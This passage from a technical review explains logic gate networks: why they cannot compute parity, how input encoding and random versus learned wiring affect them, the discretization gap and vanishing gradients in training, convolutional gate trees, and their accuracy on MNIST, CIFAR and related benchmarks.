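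Random wiring often fails to bring the relevant input bits together in one gate. Suppose a task has 50 input bits and the network has three layers of 300 gates. Even if every output gate depends on eight different bits, only about seven of the 300 output gates, on average, depend on both bits in a given pair. For a given set of three bits, the average falls to about 0.9 gates, and for a set of four, to 0.09. Such a network can test nearly any pair of bits but cannot test most combinations of four. Widening the layers helps but makes the formula longer. Learning the wiring means these combinations are no longer left to chance.

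### Parity is impossible, majority is easy

The reach limit also restricts what the whole network can compute, even though the group sum adds up thousands of output bits. Every gate is a polynomial of degree at most 2. Brändle and colleagues list all 16, including AND, which is *ab*, and XOR, which is *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. Feeding gates into gates at most doubles the degree at each layer, so after *d* layers an output bit is a polynomial of degree at most 2ᵈ in the input bits. Adding or subtracting polynomials never raises their degree, so each class score, and the difference between any two scores, also has degree at most 2ᵈ.

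Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in *Perceptrons* (1969) that this rules out *parity*, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd. Suppose a polynomial is positive whenever the parity of *n* bits is odd and negative whenever it is even. Its average over all inputs with exactly *k* ones is a polynomial in *k* whose degree is no higher than the original's. As *k* runs from 0 to *n*, this average changes sign *n* times. A polynomial of one variable that changes sign *n* times has degree at least *n*, so the original polynomial does too.

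Three layers of gates therefore cannot compute the parity of nine bits, no matter how many gates each layer has. A four-layer circuit can compute it with eight XOR gates and a few gates that pass bits along.

*Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that a single dense hidden layer of *N* ReLU units can compute every parity of up to *N* bits, and *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) cites a similar classical result for units with a hard threshold. The ReLU construction gives every input bit the same weight, so each unit receives the number of ones. The output layer then combines the units' outputs into a zigzag function that changes sign each time this number increases by one. For 784 bits, the dense layer has over 600,000 weights, while a tree of XORs needs only 783 gates but is ten layers deep.

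A gate network needs only one layer to compute *majority*, whether more than half the input bits are one, because the group sum already counts the ones in each block. For each input bit, one gate copies the bit into the "yes" block and another puts its negation into the "no" block. The "yes" block then has the larger sum exactly when ones outnumber zeros.

A shallow gate network therefore handles tasks well when a vote among many small tests can settle them, but does poorly when the meaning of one bit depends on many others at once. Parity is the extreme case of such dependence, though nobody expects it to determine the label of an image or a credit record. The Adult task is near the easy end, since logistic regression, which takes a weighted vote of single features, does as well on it as logic gates do.

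### What the input encoding discards

No circuit can recover detail that the thermometer code discards. With *K* thresholds, the code distinguishes *K* + 1 levels, so it carries at most log₂(*K* + 1) bits of information per value. Three thresholds reduce an eight-bit colour value to four levels, or at most two bits. The 9,216 input bits that Brändle and colleagues use therefore hold at most 6,144 bits of information about an image that was stored in 24,576 bits.

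The code reaches this maximum only if all levels are equally common. If 70% of the values fall into one of the four levels and 10% into each of the others, the three bits carry about 1.36 bits of information. Placing the thresholds so that each level receives the same share of the data achieves the maximum.

More thresholds preserve more detail but require many more input bits. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim et al., 2026) uses 15 thresholds per colour value, which keeps up to four bits of information per value and turns one CIFAR image into 46,080 input bits. Keeping all 256 levels would take 255 thresholds per value and more than 780,000 input bits. Finer encoding also reduces the share of the input that each output bit can depend on. An output bit that depends on 64 input bits covers 0.7% of the input with three thresholds per value and 0.14% with fifteen.

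Ordinary binary numbers would keep all 256 levels in eight bits, but they work poorly as inputs to gates. Constantinides gives the example of 011111 and 100000, which are consecutive numbers but differ in every bit. A small change in the input can therefore flip many bits, which works against the continuity that he considers central to generalization. Binary codes also require gates to combine more bits. Testing whether a pixel exceeds 100 can take a single bit of a thermometer code, but it takes all eight bits of a binary code, which is as many as three layers can combine.

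Losing information lowers accuracy only if the label depends on it. Brändle and colleagues found in preliminary tests that training on MNIST-style images worked about equally well with the original grey values and with a single threshold per pixel. Kresse and colleagues gave their numeric features at most 20 levels (about 4.3 bits), and only five on German Credit. Finer differences in loan amount could matter, but a dataset of 1,000 people has few examples to learn them from.

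### Small circuits have fewer ways to overfit

The same restrictions also leave a model with fewer possible settings, and so with fewer ways to overfit, which means matching the training examples without capturing the pattern behind them. With fixed wiring, *G* gates can form only 16^*G* different networks, or four bits of choice per gate. A six-input lookup table has 64 bits of choice, one for each stored bit.

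A finite number of networks allows a simple guarantee. Take one network chosen before seeing the data, and *m* independent training examples. Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of its training accuracy exceeding its true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2*m*ε²). Training chooses among all 16^*G* networks, and the union bound covers every possible choice by multiplying this probability by 16^*G*. Setting the product to 5% and solving for ε gives

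ε = √((*G* ln 16 + ln 20) / 2*m*).

Kresse and colleagues trained on 29,461 examples, 64% of the 46,033 Adult records. ε is 8.4 percentage points for their smallest networks, which have 150 gates, and 20.6 points for their largest, which have 900. With 95% confidence, the true accuracy of a 900-gate network is therefore at most about 21 points below its training accuracy.

This guarantee is very loose. If a 900-gate network gets 83% of its training examples right, the formula guarantees only about 62% on new people, less than the 75% from always predicting a low income. Reducing the margin to one point for 900 gates would take about 12.5 million examples. For the 5.12-million-gate network on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, the margin exceeds 100 points, so the formula guarantees nothing. Part of the looseness comes from counting 16^*G* different networks when many of them compute the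 same function. The rest comes from allowing for the worst possible choice among them, which training rarely makes.

A test set gives a much tighter bound. Kresse and colleagues held back 20% of the records, about 9,200 people. For a single finished network of any size, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true accuracy within 1.3 points of the test accuracy at the same confidence, as long as nobody used the test set to choose the network.

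A conventional network with 32-bit weights also has a finite number of settings, so the advantage of gates is only that they have fewer. Specifying 900 such weights takes 28,800 bits, compared with 3,600 for 900 gates.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, prove a guarantee of similar form for a different way of learning circuits. Their algorithm builds the circuit in *s* stages, each correcting the errors left by the previous ones. If each correction depends on at most log₂ *B* of the *B* input bits, the error on the full truth table shrinks roughly as √(*sB*/*m*). A table over log₂ *B* bits has *B* entries, so this bound also depends on the ratio of stored bits, *sB*, to examples, *m*. Unlike the bound for gate networks, it limits the error itself, because the algorithm provably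 finds a good circuit. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that the bits that matter at each stage stand out clearly from the rest. The main version also assumes that every input is equally likely, which is never true of images or census records.

### A circuit that exists may still be hard to find

The limits so far concern what a circuit can represent, but training may also fail to find a good circuit even when one exists. Gate networks learn by *gradient descent*, which makes many small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This works only if a slightly better circuit has a measurably lower error.

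Parity shows how badly that can go wrong. A tree of 63 XOR gates in six layers computes the parity of 64 bits. If one of the 32 gates in the first layer is an AND instead and all the other gates are correct, the accuracy on random inputs is 25 points away from the 50% of a coin flip. Each further AND in that layer halves the distance. With all 32 wrong, the accuracy differs from 50% by about one part in nine billion. Correcting one gate would double this difference, but detecting the change would take more than 10¹⁹ examples. If any gate copies one of its inputs, the accuracy is exactly 50% whatever the other gates do.

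A small set of examples contains enough information to identify a parity function. Even if the label is the parity of some unknown subset of the 64 bits, each example gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the subset, and Gaussian elimination finds it from about 75 examples. The ReLU construction for parity sets its weights by hand, and gradient descent from a random start struggles to find them for the same reason it struggles with gate networks. Gate networks also have vanishing gradients, since the training signal weakens as it passes back through many soft gates.

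The problem also appears, in milder form, on easier tasks. Li and colleagues trained their circuits on complete truth tables, so the circuits did not have to generalize to unseen inputs. The trained circuits reproduced 97.1% of the tables without error, compared with 98.7% to 99.9% for ReLU networks of several sizes. Some circuit can compute each of these functions, so the failures on the other 2.9% must come from the training or the chosen circuit size.

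An and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that reach alone does not determine accuracy. They trained randomly wired networks with 12,000 gates per layer on CIFAR-10. With four layers, where an output bit can depend on only 16 of the 46,080 input bits, accuracy was 50.56%. With 150 layers, reach is no longer a limit, but accuracy fell to 47.91%. They used the best available remedies for vanishing gradients and found that parameters kept changing in nearly all layers of deep networks.

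They then tried a design in which each gate takes one input from the gate directly below it and the other straight from the image. Each layer adds at most one new input bit, so after *d* layers an output depends on at most *d* + 1 bits instead of 2ᵈ. This network reached 53.59% accuracy with four layers, where each output depends on at most five bits, and 56.50% with 150 layers.

Part of its advantage over the random network comes from learning some of its wiring, since training selects each gate's image bit from 32 candidates, while the random network's wiring is fixed. But this doesn't explain why only one of the two designs improves with depth, because a version with fixed image bits also improved as it got deeper, though from a low starting accuracy. In a trained network with 100 layers, 88.4% of the gates after the first layer copied the gate below, so a typical output combined only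 about a dozen image bits.

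## Accuracy lost when gates are trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent cannot choose among gates directly, because there is nothing halfway between an AND and an OR. Petersen and colleagues therefore trained a smooth substitute for the circuit and converted it to gates afterwards. The resulting circuit can lose accuracy because the conversion picks the wrong gates, training stalls, or the wiring connects the wrong bits. A loss is due to the optimizer if the same design would classify better with other settings, and to the architecture if no settings would help.

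### The soft network and its conversion to gates

The substitute replaces each bit with a number between 0 and 1, treated as the probability that the bit is 1. Each gate then returns the probability that its output is 1, assuming that its two inputs are independent. These probabilities are given by the polynomials introduced earlier, such as *ab* for AND and *a* + *b* − 2*ab* for XOR. When both inputs are 0 or 1, the polynomials match the truth tables.

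Each unit is a mixture of all 16 gates. It stores 16 real numbers *w*₁ to *w*₁₆, and softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to one:

*p*ᵢ = e^(*w*ᵢ) / (e^(*w*₁) + … + e^(*w*₁₆)).

During training, the unit outputs the weighted average of the 16 gate formulas. A small change in any *w* changes the output slightly, so gradient descent can work. The group sum adds fractions instead of bits. *Hardening* then keeps only the gate with the largest weight at each unit. Petersen and colleagues reported all their accuracies after hardening, so the accuracy losses calculated from them already include any loss from hardening.

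*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a unit that hardens badly, with a weight of 0.4 on the gate that copies *a*, 0.3 on the gate that copies *b*, and 0.3 on OR.

| *a* | *b* | Soft unit | Copy of *a* (the gate hardening keeps) | OR (the closest gate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
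| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the correct class has 100 such units in its block, all receiving *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and a rival class has 50 votes. The soft network gives 60 votes to the correct class, which wins. After hardening, all 100 units copy *a*, so the correct class gets no votes.

Hardening can change a network's answer even when every mixture is nearly pure. Suppose a block has 1,000 units, each with 99% of its weight on "copy *a*" and 1% on "always one". If *a* is 0 at every unit, the soft block totals 10 votes and the hardened block totals none, so a rival with five votes loses before hardening and wins after it. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that selecting each gate separately can be wrong for the task even if the soft network is the best possible one, and that high confidence in each gate does not generally prevent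 this. Gerlach's alternative uses gradients to estimate how a choice of gate affects the final error, and hardens the network in stages. In tests on convolutional gate networks, these estimates were accurate for judging whether to freeze a unit at its most probable gate, but unreliable for finding more distant changes.

The independence assumption adds another error while signals are still fractions. If both inputs of an XOR carry the same signal at 0.5, the formula returns 0.5, but a bit XORed with itself is always 0. The error disappears once the units below output exactly 0 or 1.

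### The discretization gap

The *discretization gap* is the accuracy of the soft network minus that of the hardened one. On MNIST, Petersen and colleagues measured a gap of less than 0.1 percentage points, because most units had converged to a single gate by the end of training. *LILogic Net* also reports a final gap below 0.1 points, although hardening the same networks early in training would have reduced accuracy noticeably more.

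Harder tasks can leave more units undecided. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) studied networks on CIFAR-10 with 12 layers of 256,000 gates. They report that hardening can lower accuracy by 3% and that almost half of a network can remain unused. As a remedy, they make each unit act as a single gate during training. At every step, they add a random number to the logarithm of each gate's weight and use the gate with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each gate is chosen with a probability equal to its weight. The unit in the table above would act as a copy of *a* in 40% of the steps, a copy of *b* in 30% and an OR in 30%. An undecided unit therefore adds noise during training, which disappears if the unit settles on one gate.

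Picking one gate is again a discontinuous step, so it provides no useful gradient. The *straight-through estimator* avoids this by computing the output with the single gate and the gradient as if the unit had used the soft mixture. This gradient is for a slightly different function from the one the network computed, but it works in practice. Combining the estimator with Gumbel noise reduced the gap by 98% and eliminated unused gates. Each training step took about 5% longer, but the network reached the same accuracy up to 4.5 times faster overall. With Gumbel noise alone, the network learned slightly faster but the gap was larger.

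Yousefi and colleagues explain the improvement by the shape of the error surface. With noise, training minimizes the average error in a neighborhood of the current weights, which is approximately

error + (π² / 12τ²) × curvature.

Here τ is the temperature that controls how sharply softmax favors the largest weight, and the curvature is the sum of the error's second derivatives in each weight. The factor π²/12 is half the variance of Gumbel noise. Training therefore favors flat regions, where moving from a mixture to a pure gate changes the error little. The formula omits terms of order 1/τ³, which are negligible only when τ is large. The networks learned best with τ between about 0.1 and 1, so the formula is only a rough guide in that range, though the estimated curvature did fall as τ decreased.

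The size of the gap also depends on how long training lasts. Yousefi and colleagues limited most runs to 48 hours on a graphics processor, and the gap in the ordinary soft networks was still shrinking when training stopped, though more slowly in deeper networks. Unfinished training may therefore explain part of the gap they measured.

The gap comes from the training method, since a different method removes it without changing the wiring or the number of gates. A network without this gap can still be inaccurate. An and colleagues used single gates throughout training, so the circuit they trained was the one they would deploy, but their randomly wired networks still misclassified about half of the CIFAR-10 images.

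### Vanishing gradients

*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) reports that, with the original random starting weights, each gate shrinks the training signal passing back through it to 10–20% of its size. After six layers, less than 0.01% of the signal remains.

Rüttgers and colleagues attribute the problem to the pairing of the 16 gates into eight sets of opposites. If input *a* rises slightly, the output of AND rises by *b* times that amount, and the output of its negation, NAND, falls by the same amount as AND rises. When both gates have similar weights, as they usually do at the start of training, the two effects nearly cancel. The unit then hardly responds to its input, so almost no gradient passes back through it.

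*Residual initialization*, a 2024 remedy for vanishing gradients, starts each unit with about 90% of its weight on copying its first input and spreads the rest evenly over the other 15 gates. The small contributions from those gates nearly cancel, so about 90% of the gradient signal reaches that input. A chain of 40 such units retains between 1% and 2% of the signal. During training, a unit can replace the copy with a real operation when that lowers the error. Units that remain copies add no gates to the deployed circuit, since a wire can replace them.

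Rüttgers and colleagues also changed what each unit stores. Sixteen weights are more than a unit needs, because different mixtures can compute the same function. An equal mix of "always one" and "always zero" gives 0.5 on every input, and so does an equal mix of "copy *a*" and "not *a*". Their version stores one number between 0 and 1 for each of the four rows of the truth table and averages the rows according to the probabilities of the inputs. Hardening rounds each number separately, which always selects the closest gate. The unit in the example above stores 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which round to 0, 1, 1 and 1, the truth table of OR.

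The four-number version does not fix vanishing gradients by itself. In a 40-layer network, the gradient reaching the first layer was about 10⁻³⁴ with the original version and 10⁻¹⁶ with the four-number version, both far too small to be useful. The four-number version worked in deep networks once combined with residual initialization. On one of the 2022 networks made 20 times deeper, it took 26,000 training steps to match the best accuracy that the original version reached in 222,000.

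The tests used CIFAR-100, which has photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and both versions started with residual initialization. Without convolution, the original version levelled off at about 28% accuracy, and the new one was more accurate at every depth. With convolution, the two were nearly equal at the standard depth, but at five times that depth the new version was more than 1.3 times as accurate. Most of this difference came from hardening, since the two differed by only a few percentage points before it. A gap that is negligible on MNIST can become the largest accuracy loss from the optimizer in a deep network on a harder task.

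### What extra depth still fails to deliver

Stable training prevents deep networks from getting worse, but Rüttgers and colleagues found that accuracy still stopped improving beyond a certain depth. They suspect that the random wiring and the input encoding are responsible. Using more thresholds per colour value improved the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network but not that of the gate network, possibly because random wiring rarely connects the extra bits usefully.

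Deep gate networks also generalize poorly to new images. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images did not close the gap between training and test accuracy, nor did dropout, which switches off random units during training. Weight decay, another standard remedy, pulls stored numbers towards zero. It is unsuitable for the four-number version because a stored zero gives an output of 0.5, so weight decay would push every row of the truth table towards the midpoint between false and true.

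An and colleagues offer a more specific explanation of why adding depth fails. In a deep randomly wired network, a gate near the input affects almost every output gate. Some outputs would benefit if that gate changed one way and others if it changed the opposite way, so their signals partly cancel. Other early gates receive almost no usable signal from any output. The researchers measured both problems before the first training step, so the problems come from the wiring.

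Restricting each class to its own part of the network restored the missing signals but left conflicts among outputs of the same class. The design described earlier, in which each gate reads the gate below it and one bit of the image, removes these conflicts by giving every output a private chain of gates. An and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the outputs of each layer. Its accuracy declined slowly in the deeper layers of the randomly wired networks but rose in those with private chains. The architecture therefore affects how well the optimizer works, and some of the accuracy lost in deep networks cannot be attributed to either one alone.

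*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* addresses the same weak signals but keeps the architecture and changes only the training, using an ordinary neural network as the teacher.

### What random wiring costs

Random wiring wastes gates. On MNIST, a gate that reads two corner pixels contributes almost nothing, since the corners are blank in nearly every image. With learned wiring, training selects each gate input from several candidate bits. During training, the input is a softmax mixture of the candidates. Afterwards, the network keeps only the most probable candidate for each input, so the deployed gate still has only two inputs.

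*LILogic Net* provides the cleanest comparison because its fixed and learned versions used the same training images and settings. The table gives the most accurate learned version for each size.

| Task and circuit | Fixed wiring | Learned wiring | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer of 8,000 gates | 91.48% | 98.45% | 7.0 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 8,000 | 97.69% | 98.79% | 1.1 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 32,000 | 98.52% | 98.89% | 0.4 |
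| CIFAR-10, 1 layer of 8,000 | 44.08% | 55.11% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 layer of 64,000 | 49.17% | 57.66% | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 layers of 128,000 | 54.76% | 60.98% | 6.2 |

In a single layer, gradients don't pass through other gates, and the final discretization gap was below 0.1 points. The architecture must therefore account for nearly all of the 7 and 11 points lost by the single-layer networks of 8,000 gates. Larger networks lose less because some random input pairs are bound to be useful when there are enough of them. On CIFAR-10, even 256,000 gates did not make up for random wiring.

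Kresse, Yu and Lampert (2025), in *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks*, calculate that considering every possible connection in the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network with 12,000 gates and 30,720 input bits takes about 3 gigabytes for the connection weights. They gave each gate input only eight candidates, which takes 1.5 megabytes, and replaced the four weakest candidates every 20 training steps. All networks had three layers of 12,000 gates and trained for two hours. Accuracy was 49.8% with fixed wiring, 51.6% with eight candidates that never changed, and about 56% with regular replacement, which matched the version that considered every connection. Doubling the width of the network with fixed wiring raised its accuracy by only 1.5 points.

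These gains came from learning the wiring of the first layer alone. Learning the second layer's wiring as well raised accuracy slightly, from 55.8% to 56.6% in one run, but adding the third lowered it to 55.6%. Training accuracy kept rising, so the drop came from overfitting, not from gates that cannot express the task or an optimizer that gets stuck. Better regularization might recover the lost accuracy.

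### Learned wiring gives the optimizer more to get wrong

*Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues, 2026) lets every gate connect to any output of the previous layer. An added layer can then copy the layer before it, so a deeper network can represent everything a shallower one of the same width can. If accuracy on the training task collapses as layers are added, the cause is therefore the optimizer.

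At the usual learning rate of 0.01, accuracy on MNIST fell from 98% with one layer to 82% with two, 45% with three and 15% with six. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 helped most. The researchers also applied the straight-through estimator to the gates and, more importantly, to the connections. Without it on the connections, an input may remain a blend of several wires, which no real circuit can reproduce. They also removed the two constant gates from every layer except the last, because these had become the most common type and block all information. Together with residual initialization, these changes kept training stable up to ten layers. Six-layer networks reached 96.5% to 98.8% accuracy, depending on width, with a discretization gap of at most 0.9 points.

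Layers beyond the second still added little accuracy on MNIST. Depth helped more on Yin-Yang, an artificial task where the network must combine the bits of a point's two coordinates to assign it to one of four regions. With 500 gates per layer, accuracy on Yin-Yang rose from 94.4% with one layer to 98.7% with five.

Networks of six-input lookup tables can lose accuracy in training, a problem nobody has yet solved. Mommen and colleagues trained networks with 2,000 such tables per layer and fully learned wiring. Converting the table entries to bits reduced MNIST accuracy from 99.1% to 98.9% with two layers, and from 99.2% to 93.7% with six. Straight-through training did not remove the gap, a higher learning rate made the networks worse, and the cause remains unknown. With fixed random wiring, networks of six-input tables also lost accuracy when depth increased from three layers to six, while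 networks of two-input tables did not. At least with this method, a shallow network is therefore the better choice for a designer who wants to verify a network of larger tables.

### Fewer gates for the same accuracy

Mommen and colleagues reached 98.92% accuracy on MNIST with two layers of 8,000 gates. They base their main claim about size on a different network, which has one layer of 8,000 gates and reached 98.45%. The comparable network from 2022 reached 98.47% with 384,000 randomly wired gates, 48 times as many.

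Some of that reduction comes from other changes in training. Under the same training conditions in *LILogic Net*, a network with fixed wiring reached 98.52% accuracy with 128,000 gates, and one with learned wiring reached 98.45% with 8,000. Learned wiring therefore reduced the gate count about 16-fold.

Having fewer gates makes a chip smaller and cheaper, and it also shortens the formula used for verification. Checking a global property requires two copies of the network, so 384,000 gates take up to 3.1 million clauses, while 8,000 gates take up to 64,000. The vote counters also shrink, because the smaller network has 800 output bits for each digit, compared with 6,400 in the 2022 network.

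The counters also take up most of the hardware. On a reprogrammable chip built from six-input tables, the gates of the 8,000-gate network in *LILogic Net* use 3,491 tables, while the complete classifier with its counters uses 14,076. Removing gates from the earlier layers therefore leaves most of the circuit and most of the formula in place. Learned wiring is more useful where it allows a narrower output layer. In one of the tests by Mommen and colleagues, a single layer of 1,000 gates with 16 candidates per input reached 92.83% on MNIST, while 8,000 gates with fixed wiring reached 91.16%. The narrower layer reduces the number of bits to count for each digit from 800 to 100.

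A SAT solver can also shrink a finished network without changing any prediction. Kresse, Yu and Lampert remove a gate if another gate in the same layer gives the same output for every possible input, and connect its successors to the remaining one. To avoid comparing every pair, they first simplify each gate's formula and sort the gates into groups that might match, then run the solver only within each group. They tested this on the CIFAR-10 networks with 36,000 gates, after deleting gates that nothing reads:

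| Layers with learned wiring | Gates before the equivalence check | Gates after | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 32,058 | 31,897 | 0.5% |
| First two | 33,575 | 31,774 | 5.4% |
| All three | 35,514 | 31,436 | 11.5% |

The check mostly removes duplicates that learning the deeper wiring created. It could find more if it were limited to valid inputs. In a thermometer code, for example, T1 AND T2 always equals T2, but the check treats the two bits as independent and keeps both gates.

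Because this pruning preserves every output, a proof about the smaller circuit also holds for the original. Kresse, Yu and Lampert also tried a more aggressive method that merges gates with similar outputs on the training images. It reduced a network from 9,000 gates to about 4,500, and the pruned network was as accurate as one trained at that size. But the pruned circuit may differ from the original on other inputs, so a proof about it does not carry over to the original.

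Neither *LILogic Net* nor Kresse, Yu and Lampert measured how long a solver takes to prove robustness or fairness for the smaller networks. Rüttgers and colleagues and Mommen and colleagues likewise compare accuracy, resources used in training, and size. A network with 48 times fewer gates won't necessarily be 48 times faster to verify, because a solver quickly eliminates copies and duplicates, and a compact network may contain fewer of them. The equivalence checks don't show how long these proofs would take either, because comparing two gates in the third layer involves at most 16 input bits and no vote counts, whereas a global robustness query involves every input bit and every vote.

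## Measured accuracy on images

Logic gate networks classify handwritten digits as accurately as conventional networks. They are less accurate on colour photographs, and the gap grows as the photographs become more varied. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained as gates on five benchmarks. Tiny-ImageNet has small photographs in 200 classes, and ImageNet-32 has shrunken copies of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The Tiny-ImageNet result comes from *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

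| Task | Gates | Accuracy | Conventional baseline | Accuracy cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2022 | 384,000 | 98.47% | Dense network with 22.6 million weights, 98.40% | −0.1 |
| MNIST, 2024 | 1.27 million | 99.35% | LowBitNN, a low-precision network, 99.2% | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2022 | 5.12 million | 62.14% | ResNet-20, 91.25% | 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2024 | 61 million | 86.29% | ResNet-20, 91.25% | 5.0 |
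| CIFAR-100, 2025, no convolution | 384,000 | 22.54% | Dense network, 22.77% | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 2025, convolution | about 3 million | 30.96% | The same dense network, 22.77% | −8.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 2026 | about 60 million | 13.35% | None reported | Unknown |
| ImageNet-32, 2025 | 1.5 million | Plotted as a curve | Dense network with three layers of 512 units | Positive above 100 classes |

The 2022 rows are from Petersen and colleagues, the 2024 rows from *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, and the 2025 rows from Brändle and colleagues. Kaiming He and colleagues reported the ResNet-20 figure when they introduced the design in 2015. The approximate gate counts follow from the published layer sizes.

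The convolutional gate network beats a dense network by eight points on CIFAR-100, but the dense network has no convolution. The two tie when neither uses convolution, so the lead does not come from using gates. On Tiny-ImageNet, Park and colleagues compare gate networks only with each other. Random guessing is right 0.5% of the time there, and ordinary convolutional networks commonly exceed 50%, so the gate networks probably trail them by around 40 points or more.

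The best method of Park and colleagues reaches 99.10% on MNIST but 77.00% on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Both tasks have the same ten digits as classes, so the number of classes does not explain the drop. The house numbers, however, vary in colour, lighting, typeface and background. Coarse inputs may also explain part of the drop, since the SVHN network had only two thresholds per colour value.

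Losing detail in the input can lower accuracy as much in conventional networks as in gate networks. Fashion-MNIST contains grey images of clothing in the same format as MNIST. Brändle and colleagues trained gate networks and dense networks on the grey values, then tested both with each pixel reduced to one bit. Accuracy fell from 88.90% to 78.35% for the gates and from 88.80% to 78.63% for a dense network. Training on one kind of input and testing on another probably made the drop larger, but the drop was nearly the same for both, so the gates themselves accounted for almost none of it.

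### Trees of gates as convolution kernels

By 2022, adding gates to randomly wired networks barely improved accuracy on CIFAR-10. Petersen and colleagues raised the number of gates from 1.28 million to 5.12 million and gained 1.4 percentage points. Random wiring treats an image as an unordered list of bits, so the network has to learn separately at every position that neighbouring pixels form edges and shapes.

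A convolutional network avoids this by applying the same small pattern detector, called a *kernel*, at every position in the image. Conventional kernels multiply the pixels in a small window by weights and add the results. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* replaces this sum with a tree of gates. On CIFAR-10, each tree reads eight bits from a window of 3 by 3 positions. Four gates combine these bits in pairs, two more combine the four results, and a final gate returns one bit. Which bits each tree reads is chosen at random and stays fixed, while training selects the seven gates.

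For example, a smaller tree with three gates can detect an edge. One gate checks whether a pixel is bright and its right-hand neighbour is dark. The second makes the same check one row lower, and the third takes the AND of both results. Applying the tree across the image produces a map with a 1 wherever a bright area ends at a vertical edge. Later layers apply their own trees to such maps.

*OR pooling* then shrinks each map by replacing every 2-by-2 square of bits with their OR, which records whether the pattern occurred anywhere in that square. Conventional networks similarly keep the largest of four numbers, which for bits is the OR. During training, when the values are still fractions, the network also keeps the largest of the four, so the gradient passes back through only that value. Together with recomputing the values inside each tree, this cuts the memory needed for training by about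 90%.

Repeated ORs could fill the maps with ones and erase the information in them. In the layer the researchers examined, 66.5% of the bits after pooling were ones at the start of training. Training soon reduced this share to about the level of a network without pooling, although the training objective had no term for reducing it.

The CIFAR-10 design uses four rounds of trees and pooling, followed by three randomly wired layers and the group sum. It has 23 layers of gates, so the reach limit of 2ᵈ exceeds eight million bits and no longer excludes any part of the image.

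Convolution reduces what the network must learn, but it does not shorten the formula for a SAT solver. The formula needs a separate copy of each tree for every position, so a single seven-gate tree in the first layer becomes 7,168 gates on an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The published gate counts include these copies. Verifying a global property requires two copies of the whole network. For the 61-million-gate network, the gates in both copies could need up to 488 million clauses, about 68,000 times as many as for the largest logic gate network verified so far.

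Counting votes also takes a large share of the gates. After simplification, the trained part of the largest MNIST network has about 698,000 gates, and most of the other 570,000 or so add up the votes.

### What produced the gain on CIFAR-10

Between 2022 and 2024, the best accuracy of a network trained as gates on CIFAR-10 rose by 24 points. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* measured the contribution of several parts by changing them one at a time in a network with 28.9 million gates:

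| Change | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.99% | |
| Random starting gates instead of residual initialization | 76.18% | 8.8 |
| A single gate as each kernel instead of a tree | 80.98% | 4.0 |
| No OR pooling | 81.45% | 3.5 |
| Each tree reads from up to eight maps instead of two | 83.53% | 1.5 |
| No weight decay | 83.94% | 1.1 |

Removing the remedy for vanishing gradients lowers accuracy the most, and training at this depth was unstable without it. When each kernel is a single gate instead of a tree, accuracy stays near 81%. The trees therefore add a useful four points, but most of the gain over the 2022 result doesn't depend on them.

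The test leaves out two other aids given to the three largest networks. Their input had 32 brightness levels per colour instead of four, and it passed through fixed, hand-designed detectors for edges and curves before the first trained layer. These networks also learned to imitate the class scores of a conventional neural network.

The smaller networks used neither the fixed detectors nor the teacher, so they give a cleaner comparison with the 2022 networks. One with 3.08 million gates and three thresholds per colour value reached 71.01%, while the best 2022 network reached 62.14% with 5.12 million gates and 31 thresholds. Convolution and the changes that came with it therefore added about nine points, even with fewer gates and coarser inputs. The next larger network, with 16 million gates, reached 80.17%, but it also used finer inputs, the fixed detectors and the teacher.

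At small sizes, learning the wiring works about as well as convolution. *LILogic Net* reached 60.98% with 256,000 gates and no convolution, while the smallest convolutional network reached 60.38% with about 400,000. The two approaches scale differently, however. Doubling *LILogic Net* from 128,000 to 256,000 gates raised its accuracy by less than a point, from 60.13% to 60.98%. Its single layer of 128,000 gates took 157 minutes to train with fully learned wiring, compared with about four minutes with fixed wiring.

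Binarized networks were still more accurate than gate networks in 2024, though they needed far more gates. The XNOR-Net in the comparison matched the largest gate network at 86.28%, but it needs 1.78 billion gates when translated into them, 29 times as many. Other binarized networks reached 88.6% with 4.1 billion gates and 91% with 87 billion. Each multiply-add operation in a binarized network takes about eight gates but has only one weight with two possible values, whereas a single trained gate has 16 possible settings.

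Later studies have not matched the 2024 accuracies with the same basic architecture. Brändle and colleagues trained a minimally modified version of the network with 3.08 million gates, also with three thresholds, and reached at most 65.23%, nearly six points below the original. Park and colleagues reached 68.56% with 576 trees in the first layer, compared with 80.17% for the 2024 network with 512 trees. Park and colleagues trained on the labels without a teacher, and they mention fixed edge detectors for CIFAR-100 but not for CIFAR-10.

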